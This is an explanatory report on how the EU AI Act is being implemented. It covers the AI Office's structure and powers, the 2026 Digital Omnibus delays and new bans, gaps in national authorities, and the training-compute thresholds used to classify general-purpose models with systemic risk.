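# How the EU AI Act is being implemented, and how the AI Office uses outside technical safety research

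## The AI Act, the AI Office and the bodies around it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It binds any company that puts an AI product on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act concerns how people use AI. A smaller part, which took shape late in the negotiations, concerns the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises this part through its AI Office.

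### Rules for uses, and rules for models

For AI systems the Act resembles product-safety law: the more a use can hurt people, the heavier the duties.

At the top, Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to add to this list AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

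High-risk systems are the category below the banned practices. A system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check before sale, or because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The provider must meet standards for training data, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and put the system through a conformity assessment.

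A third group carries only transparency duties. For example, companies whose systems generate images or text must mark the output as artificial. The Act leaves everything else unregulated, except that companies must support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the 2026 amendment, they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, or research and development on a model or system before it reaches the market.

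This scheme works only if someone can say what a system is for. The Commission based its original proposal of April 2021 on the scheme, but large language models fit it badly because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter observe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that its popularity took EU legislators by surprise.

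The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, settled its negotiating position six days after that launch. It wanted some of the high-risk requirements to cover "general-purpose AI systems", but left the Commission to work out the details later. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, attributes the deferral to lobbying by large technology companies, which hoped to shift responsibility to the firms that use their models. The motive is the group's interpretation, but a note that the Council of the European Union (2023) circulated during the final talks also describes the deferral.

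Parliament went further in May 2023, when two of its committees agreed a text with duties for the providers of "foundation models", then the usual name for large models trained on broad data. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Parliament wanted to regulate these models before anyone built them into a product, and to write the requirements into the law itself.

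The disagreement nearly made the negotiations fail. About a month before the final deal, members of Parliament walked out of a meeting because some governments had asked for foundation models to be exempt, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. In its note, the Council argued that the two institutions had the same concerns and had only targeted different points in the supply chain. It proposed a compromise that used a new, technology-neutral term, "general-purpose AI model". Negotiators settled the matter in the first 22 hours of the December 2023 talks, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

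The final text mostly supports that judgement, because the duties on model developers are law. Codes still have a lesser role. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use as one way to show that they meet those duties.

### From a model to a product

The rest of the subject depends on a few terms from Article 3 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces with the 2026 amendments. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, text, an image, a recommendation or a decision. A model is the trained component inside a system. It needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains in *Step 1 classify whether your software is regulated*. A general-purpose AI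 model (GPAI model) is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many products.

A provider is a company or person that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not customers pay. A downstream provider builds a system on a model, often one that another company made.

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it in Europe. The company is then the provider of a GPAI model. It also offers the public a chat service built on the model. That service is an AI system, and the company is its provider too. Because the service can serve many purposes, it is a general-purpose AI system under recital 100 of the Act (in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100*). A software firm in Lyon that buys access to the same model and builds a tool to rank job applicants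 is a downstream provider. Its tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list. A supermarket chain that uses the tool to hire cashiers is a deployer under the Act.

The first company has duties for its model regardless of what others build on it, and the Lyon firm has duties for the tool. But the Lyon firm knows little about how the model was developed or where it fails, and it needs to know both to document its tool properly. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker of a high-risk system needs from its supplier.

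The line between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. The Act defines a GPAI model as a kind of "AI model" but never defines "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the same gap in governance texts generally, and argues that it creates practical difficulties where a law gives model providers and system providers different duties. For example, a safety filter that a developer runs alongside its model could be classed as part of the model or part of the system.

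The strictest rules depend on the term "systemic risk". It means a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

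It also comes from the model itself rather than from any particular use of it. If the model in the example could guide an untrained person towards a biological weapon, inspecting the recruitment tool would not reveal this, and the danger would remain if the Lyon firm went out of business. This is the main reason for supervising models separately, and it explains why the duties come in two layers. All GPAI providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, a blog of the law firm DLA Piper). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, manage the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

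### What the AI Office is

The European Commission created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision took effect in February 2024, before Parliament and Council had formally adopted the Act, so that preparations could begin at once.

The AI Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, and works under that department's annual management plan. It is not an EU agency and, unlike agencies such as ENISA, which works on cybersecurity, it has no legal personality or management board of its own.

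Article 3 of the Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. "The AI Office" and "the Commission" therefore often refer to the same legal power, and writers use them interchangeably. Christoph, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), for example, lists fines among the AI Office's new powers and a few paragraphs later has the Commission imposing them. Both descriptions are correct, because AI Office staff investigate and prepare the case, and the Commission makes the decision that binds the company.

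The 2024 decision gave the AI Office a long list of tasks. On general-purpose models, it is to

- develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating what models can do;
- watch for unforeseen risks, and respond to alerts from scientific advisers;
- investigate possible infringements, which includes collecting complaints and evaluating models;
- encourage codes of practice and monitor how well they work.

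The AI Office also helps the Commission write guidelines and secondary legislation, prepares requests for technical standards, and supports national authorities in applying the bans and the high-risk rules. Beyond supervision, it is meant to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe, support start-ups, contribute to competitiveness and represent the Union's approach abroad. The office therefore promotes an industry while policing part of it, which is common within the Commission but awkward for a safety supervisor.

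The AI Office's structure reflects its double brief. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed six units in May 2026: Excellence in AI and Robotics, Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. To judge by their titles, four of the six units deal mainly with research, innovation and uptake. Regulation and Compliance handles investigations and sanctions, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*. The AI Safety unit matters most for technical work on the largest models. Most of its staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Parliament in a reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's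 AI Office*.

The AI Office can also draw on another Commission service, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, for testing. Under the 2024 decision, the Office must work with the Centre on evaluating models.

### Who supervises what

The Commission alone supervises GPAI models. Responsibility for supervising AI systems depends on who made the system and where it runs, and the Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for more systems.

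| Object of supervision | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| GPAI models | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying GPAI model | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| Other AI systems on the market | National authorities |
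| AI systems that EU institutions use or put into service | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

In the invented case, the AI Office would supervise the model and the chat service, and the French authorities would supervise the recruitment tool. Under the exceptions in the second row, national authorities still supervise certain sensitive fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors to help with monitoring.

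Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. A national authority that suspects an infringement in a system the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request, but cannot take over the case. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

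The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board) has one representative from each member state, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as an observer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65*. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Board advises and coordinates but cannot impose sanctions. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code of practice covers model developers' legal obligations.

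Two further bodies, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel, bring in people from outside government. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of both in June 2026, for two-year terms. The Advisory Forum represents interests as well as expertise, with members from industry (including small firms), universities and civil society. The EU's fundamental rights agency, ENISA and the standardisation bodies hold permanent seats. The forum advises on the Act broadly, including standards and problems of implementation. The Scientific Panel has a narrower remit, and its 60 independent experts concentrate on GPAI models, systemic risks and the methods for classifying and evaluating models.

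The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, has the smallest role of these bodies. It supervises AI systems inside EU institutions and has no authority over the companies that develop GPAI models.

Outside researchers can enter the supervision of these models in four capacities, which differ mainly in who chooses them and for whom they work:

- External evaluators are outside organisations that a provider engages to test its own model.
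- Scientific Panel members advise the AI Office and can send it a formal warning about a model, a "qualified alert".
- Contractors do research, build tools or give advice for the AI Office, which pays them through public procurement.
- Independent experts evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf, by appointment under Article 92 of the Act, and may come from the Scientific Panel.

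## The timetable, the 2026 delay and the national side of the work

The duties in the AI Act start on different dates, and in July 2026 Parliament and Council moved the dates for high-risk systems back by a year or more. The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
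| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, for models released from that day on. Deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI duties. Transparency duties for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. Marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
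| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

GPAI providers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office helped providers comply, received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Enforcement of the original bans also begins on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after they started to apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

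The transition period for older models depends on when each model reached the market. If a company released one model in July 2025 and its successor that September, it has had to meet the GPAI duties for the successor from the start, but has until August 2027 for the older model, even if it still sells both. The transition period matters less as companies replace older models. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models the duties already cover and to record their reasons.

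### What began in August and December 2026

Article 50 places transparency duties on both providers and deployers. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, for example with metadata or an invisible watermark. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when an emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation system is in use. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

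A voluntary code, separate from the GPAI Code of Practice, covers the marking and labelling. More than 180 organisations had signed it by 2 August 2026. The Commission has endorsed it as an adequate way to comply, and companies that do not sign it must be able to explain how their own methods meet the law.

Labels have limits that no code can remove. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface said that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Labels also don't show whether the content is accurate. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, objected to the exceptions. Deployers have lighter duties for deepfakes in "evidently" artistic or satirical works, but a post that is plainly satire on one account may not look like satire once someone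 else shares it. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty, and McNamee expects some people to use this exception as an easy defence.

The December bans stem from a case involving Grok, an AI assistant from Elon Musk's company. Early in 2026, it let users alter real photographs to make adults and children appear undressed, according to Digi24's *Interdicție la nivelul UE pentru imaginile sexuale generate fără consimțământ cu AI*. In January the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Parliament and Council then used the Omnibus to ban such tools.

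A ban on apps made for "nudification" is easy to write. General image generators are harder, because their makers did not intend this use and many of them could still produce such pictures. A provider of a general system therefore breaks the ban only if two conditions hold:

- the system's design or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification;
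- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse.

The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They tie adequacy partly to the state of the art, so a filter that passes in 2026 may fail later. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the banned material. According to the recitals, where national law provides a defence, the ban on child sexual abuse material does not stop legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that checks whether a system complies.

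The Brussels Times (2026) reported that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Its guidelines on the new bans were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply for at least five weeks without a final version.

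### Why the high-risk rules moved

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, the proposal would delay the high-risk deadlines by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products. Generative systems already on the market by August 2026 would have until February 2027 to mark their output. Parliament and Council accepted the new high-risk deadlines but cut the extra time for marking from six months to four.

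The proposed delay was a change of course. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reported that in September 2025 Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a committee of Parliament that an overall moratorium on the Act was "not on the table". The proposal two months later was narrower than a moratorium because it left the GPAI duties alone, but it postponed the part of the Act with the heaviest duties for ordinary companies.

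The new dates had to become law before 2 August 2026, or the old ones would take effect. A disagreement over products already covered by EU safety law delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. For most of the year, companies could not know whether they had six months or nearly two years to prepare.

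The Omnibus also lightens some duties. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. It removes machinery from the Act's ordinary high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit particular duties where sectoral law already gives equal protection. The Omnibus also lets somewhat larger firms use the simplified documentation previously meant for small ones.

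The delay most benefits systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply, because the duties do not cover them unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that a company that lawfully sells a single copy before that date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Moving the date by 16 months therefore exempts every Annex III system that enters the market in those months and does not change significantly in design, apart from systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The National Law Review tells companies that the deferral gives them more time and leaves the underlying duties unchanged. That is right for systems first sold after the new date, but a recruitment tool first sold in 2027 could stay exempt for as long as the product lasts.

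### The missing standards

Late technical standards were one of the two main official reasons for the delay. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. Article 10, for example, requires training data to meet quality criteria, but a company also needs to know which tests would satisfy an inspector. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail.

The Commission first makes a formal request for standards to the European standardisation organisations. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies, which send experts, many from industry, to a joint committee. The experts draft a standard, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, if a company follows the standard,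 authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Codes of practice do not give companies this "presumption of conformity".

Standards remain voluntary, but not using them can be expensive. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies standards that cover all of the Act's high-risk requirements, or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. To ease the shortage of approved assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies that already certify products under other EU laws also assess high-risk AI if they apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

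CEN and CENELEC missed an autumn 2025 deadline for the standards and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. If they meet that target, companies will have about eleven months before the Annex III duties begin, minus the time the Commission needs to assess and publish the standards. Parliament and Council have ordered a further request for standards that would let a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and its own sector's law. The Commission also missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and on 2 August 2026 it still had only draft guidelines.

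### The case for the delay and the case against it

The European Parliament and Council defend the delay by arguing that, without standards, guidance and national authorities, companies would have faced much higher costs than keeping the original date could justify. Industry groups said that the Act was a burden and left them too little time to prepare. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, also called for a postponement. These arguments reflected a concern about competitiveness, especially against the United States, where the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

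In September 2025, before the Commission had published its proposal, 31 digital rights organisations, including European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, wrote to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen to oppose delaying the Act. They argued that each further delay would put people's rights at risk and weaken the EU's credibility as a champion of rights-respecting regulation. They also blamed the Commission's slow response for national governments' hesitation. Their main example was Hungary, which had passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events, a use legal experts considered illegal under the bans that already applied.

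The lack of standards is a stronger argument for delay than the lateness of national authorities. A company cannot write a harmonised standard by itself, and if it designs a compliance system before the standard exists, it may have to pay again to rebuild it. The governments that had failed to appoint authorities also sat in the Council that approved the delay, so they gained time partly because of their own lateness. The rights groups' prediction has held up fairly well here, since many governments were still late more than a year after the letter, but this does not show that a firmer Commission would have made them act sooner.

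### The systems that the AI Office supervises itself

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 75 to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Parliament and Council justified this by the reach of such systems and the need for consistent decisions, since the Commission already supervises both the models and the platforms.

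Ownership can therefore determine which authority supervises a tool. If the model's maker in the invented case bought the Lyon firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the recruitment tool from the French authorities, even though the tool had not changed. Recruitment is not among the fields that the law reserves for national authorities. The supermarket chain that uses the tool would stay under national supervision, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they belong to the provider's group.

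For these systems the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can ask a company for information, which the company may decline to give, or require it by a binding decision. It can also order a company to give access to a system and explain it. Its officials can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and national police may assist them if the company resists. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must obtain it first.

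If the Office suspects a breach, it can open an investigation. It must send the company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. If the company offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise, the Office can order changes and impose fines. To force compliance, it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

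The AI Office's new duties include responsibility for the outside conformity assessments that some high-risk systems in this group need before they reach the market. It must entrust these assessments to an approved body, and the provider pays. Providers of high-risk systems in the group must also report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to a national authority. For AI inside a large platform, the Office starts from the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires. It can still open its own investigation if the system appears to have problems that those documents don't show.

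### National authorities

National authorities oversee all other AI systems on the market. Each government had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 and choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this role as the central contact for the AI Office and other member states' authorities. Article 70, which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, also requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff, technology and infrastructure.

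Most governments missed the deadline. Just after it passed, only seven countries had appointed a regulator, according to ECO's *Portugal is not alone*, and France, Germany and Italy were not among them. By March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found. The latest count dates from November 2026 and comes with the Commission's confirmation, in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek press report:

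| Position in November 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| No authority chosen | 6 (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia) |
| Provisional choice, awaiting formal approval | 10 |
| Authority formally in place | 11 |

The figure in the last row is the 27 member states minus the 16 that were late. The three counts suggest slow progress, but they measure slightly different things, so they do not form a precise trend. They also cover only appointments, and a country can name an authority but give it hardly any staff. The Commission acknowledged in August that enforcement would depend on adequate resources as well as designation.

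When the transparency duties began in August 2026, they applied to Danish companies like any others, but Denmark had no national authority to supervise compliance or take complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). People can still go to court over a banned system, as they can anywhere in the EU, but a lawsuit costs far more than a complaint and an individual cannot inspect a company's records.

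The gap affects the AI Office too. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of the large providers must send its request through the single point of contact, so a country without a contact point has no proper channel for such requests. The Office also relies on national authorities for help with inspections on their territory. From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and report the results to the market surveillance authority (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

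Hungary is the most troubling case on the list. Experts believe one of its laws conflicts with an existing ban, and it has not chosen the authority that would enforce the ban there. Its government would appoint that authority, which suggests the delay may not be purely administrative.

The Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against a government that misses the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. During the Omnibus talks, Germany suggested giving governments more time or a pause before any such procedure, and Ireland asked for the idea to be considered further, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026). The final text kept the 2025 deadline. In November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking it to begin formal proceedings against the countries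 that had missed it.

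## Deciding which models carry systemic risk

As supervisor of GPAI models, the Commission must first establish which models the duties cover and which of those carry systemic risk. Both answers depend mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Articles 51 and 52 of the Act contain the rules on systemic risk, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in the details. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

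### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a GPAI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, which are hard for a company to check. The Commission decided it could not list the tasks, so it normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt.

That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated that eight unnamed models of about this size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its draft had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields noted. The Commission raised it after dropping several example models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

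The rule has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, while a model below the compute threshold is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

Developers often release new versions, so the Commission also had to decide what counts as one model. It considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and treats whatever the same provider later builds on that run as the same model. The compute count and the compliance deadline therefore carry over to new versions. On this reading, if a model reached the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to bring a 2026 update into compliance.

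### The 10²⁵ presumption

A GPAI model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because a model's capabilities can't be tested before it is trained, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

For a conventional large language model, the usual estimate needs only two figures:

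training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words in which a model processes text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two invented models show how the estimate works:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 70 billion |
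| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Over the 10²⁵ line? | Yes | No |

A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In its example, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about four weeks to train the larger model.

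The Commission accepts either method, as long as the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well ahead of a large training run and know roughly how much compute they will use, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must track the total for the rest of the model's life. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure.

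*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, suggests that developers typically know that a model will reach the compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. A notification at that stage alerts the AI Office that a model is coming but provides little information about its risks, because there is nothing to test yet. The study recommends further notifications when training ends and when the model is final.

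A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider can support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

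Safeguards do not exempt a model from being classified as carrying systemic risk. The Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and that the provider should count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce it.

The Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response before rejecting the arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. It can reverse that decision if the facts change substantially or the provider's information turns out to be misleading.

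### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include compute, the number of parameters, the training data, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

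The smaller model in the example could therefore come under the stricter rules if it performed as well as the leading models. The extra duties would apply from the day the Commission told the provider of its decision. After six months the provider could ask for a reassessment, but only if it had new reasons.

Article 52(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, also lets the Commission designate a model whose provider failed to give notice. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider also risks a fine.

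It is hard to predict how readily the Commission would designate a model below the threshold. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document listed several implementing rules as low priority, including the criteria for designation. The Commission can designate models without further rules, but a provider just below the threshold has little guidance beyond the annex.

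### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models made by others. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, which as a rule of thumb means that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger model in the example and 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smaller one.

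Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the limit. If the Lyon firm that builds recruitment software trained the larger model on another billion tokens, it would use 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the limit. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A firm that passes the limit when modifying an ordinary GPAI model has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm takes on the full set of duties, including notification.

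Developers often keep their training compute secret. A firm that does not know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other GPAI model. These figures are only a fallback, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the general rule. The fallback can be much stricter than the general rule, which would set a limit ten times higher for an original model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. When a developer does not disclose its compute, its customers can therefore face duties that they would otherwise avoid.

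The one-third rule has a weakness, because a modification that uses little compute can still matter a great deal. The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk. That seems right, but developers may not be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications either. Erben and colleagues note that training after the main run can greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little compute. Another study in the same JRC collection proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour.

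### What the simple estimate leaves out

The formula fits a model that uses all its parameters for every token and learns only from existing text, but three common techniques don't meet those conditions.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the threshold, if all the parameters are counted, but 4.5 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold, if only those in use are counted. The second figure is much closer to the number of operations the computers perform. The Commission recommends the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for each token.

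In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate those attempts. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training. If the smaller model in the example used the same share, its total would be 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. It would reach the threshold if the share were 37%.

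Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can have a similar effect. Unless the data are public, the provider must count the compute used to generate them, including the samples it discarded. Suppose the smaller model's developer used a model of the same size to generate ten samples for each one it kept. Training on a little over two trillion tokens of the kept data, on top of the original 15 trillion, would take the model past 10²⁵.

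The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. However, providers can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, generating public synthetic data, and training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. They can also leave out compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. This last exception is substantial because a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability while its own compute count stays low.

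### Is compute the right test?

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate compute while planning the training run, whereas a supervisor that waits for test results learns about a dangerous model only after it exists. More compute also costs more, so the burden falls on companies with large budgets. Outsiders can in principle check the figure from hardware records without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best measure available before release, and point to data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute generally predicted text better.

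They are less confident about the stages after pre-training. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better on average across many tasks, but compute does not reliably predict performance on a particular task. This makes it an imperfect basis for a safety rule, because the concern is often a particular ability, such as helping with a biological weapon.

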